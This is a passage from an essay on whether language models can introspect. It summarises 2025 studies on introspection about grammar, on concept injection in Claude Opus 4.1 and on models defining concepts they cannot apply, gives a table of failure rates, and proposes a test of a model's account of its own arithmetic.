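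Testing whether models ever have access to their own workings is harder, because a model could describe itself correctly from general knowledge about language models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 openly available models questions such as which of two sentences is grammatical, and separately measured the probability each model gives to the sentences. If a model consults its own state, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence of this.

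Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The text of the conversation contained no clue to the concept, so the report must have depended on the model's internal state. This is evidence that the model has some access to its own states, but that access is unreliable and narrow. Noticing an added concept is very different from knowing which routes one uses to add two numbers.

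A model can also correctly explain a concept unrelated to itself and then fail to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They marked 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct, then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that the first line of an ABAB verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to supply a line in that scheme, it wrote one that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that.

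| Task, after a correct definition | Failure rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude-3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude-3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

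The rate in the first row is double the share of wrong answers. The researchers doubled it so that guessing, which is right half the time on these questions, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 27 or 28 per cent of the questions wrong, which is much better than guessing but much worse than their definitions would suggest. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the figures describe the systems of early 2025.

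Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the gap matters for how we test machines, because our tests assume human patterns of error. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept, and exams rely on this. The same inference fails for a system whose mistakes follow other patterns. The argument somewhat overstates how good this evidence is for people, since a pupil can memorise a definition just before an exam. But a memorised definition is weak evidence of understanding, and a language model's definition should count for even less, because the model can produce one for almost any concept.

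We could test a model's account of its own computation in the same way, by asking what follows from it. If Claude really carried the 1, its errors of exactly ten should occur mostly in sums that need a carry, such as 36 + 59, and seldom in sums that don't, such as 31 + 52. If it estimates the size and works out the last digit separately, errors of ten should occur in both. An experimenter could ask the model to predict, before it adds anything, which sums it will get wrong and by how much, and then ask a similar model that has seen the same record of past errors to predict the first model's mistakes. If the first model's predictions were better, it would have used information about its own computation to reach a new conclusion.
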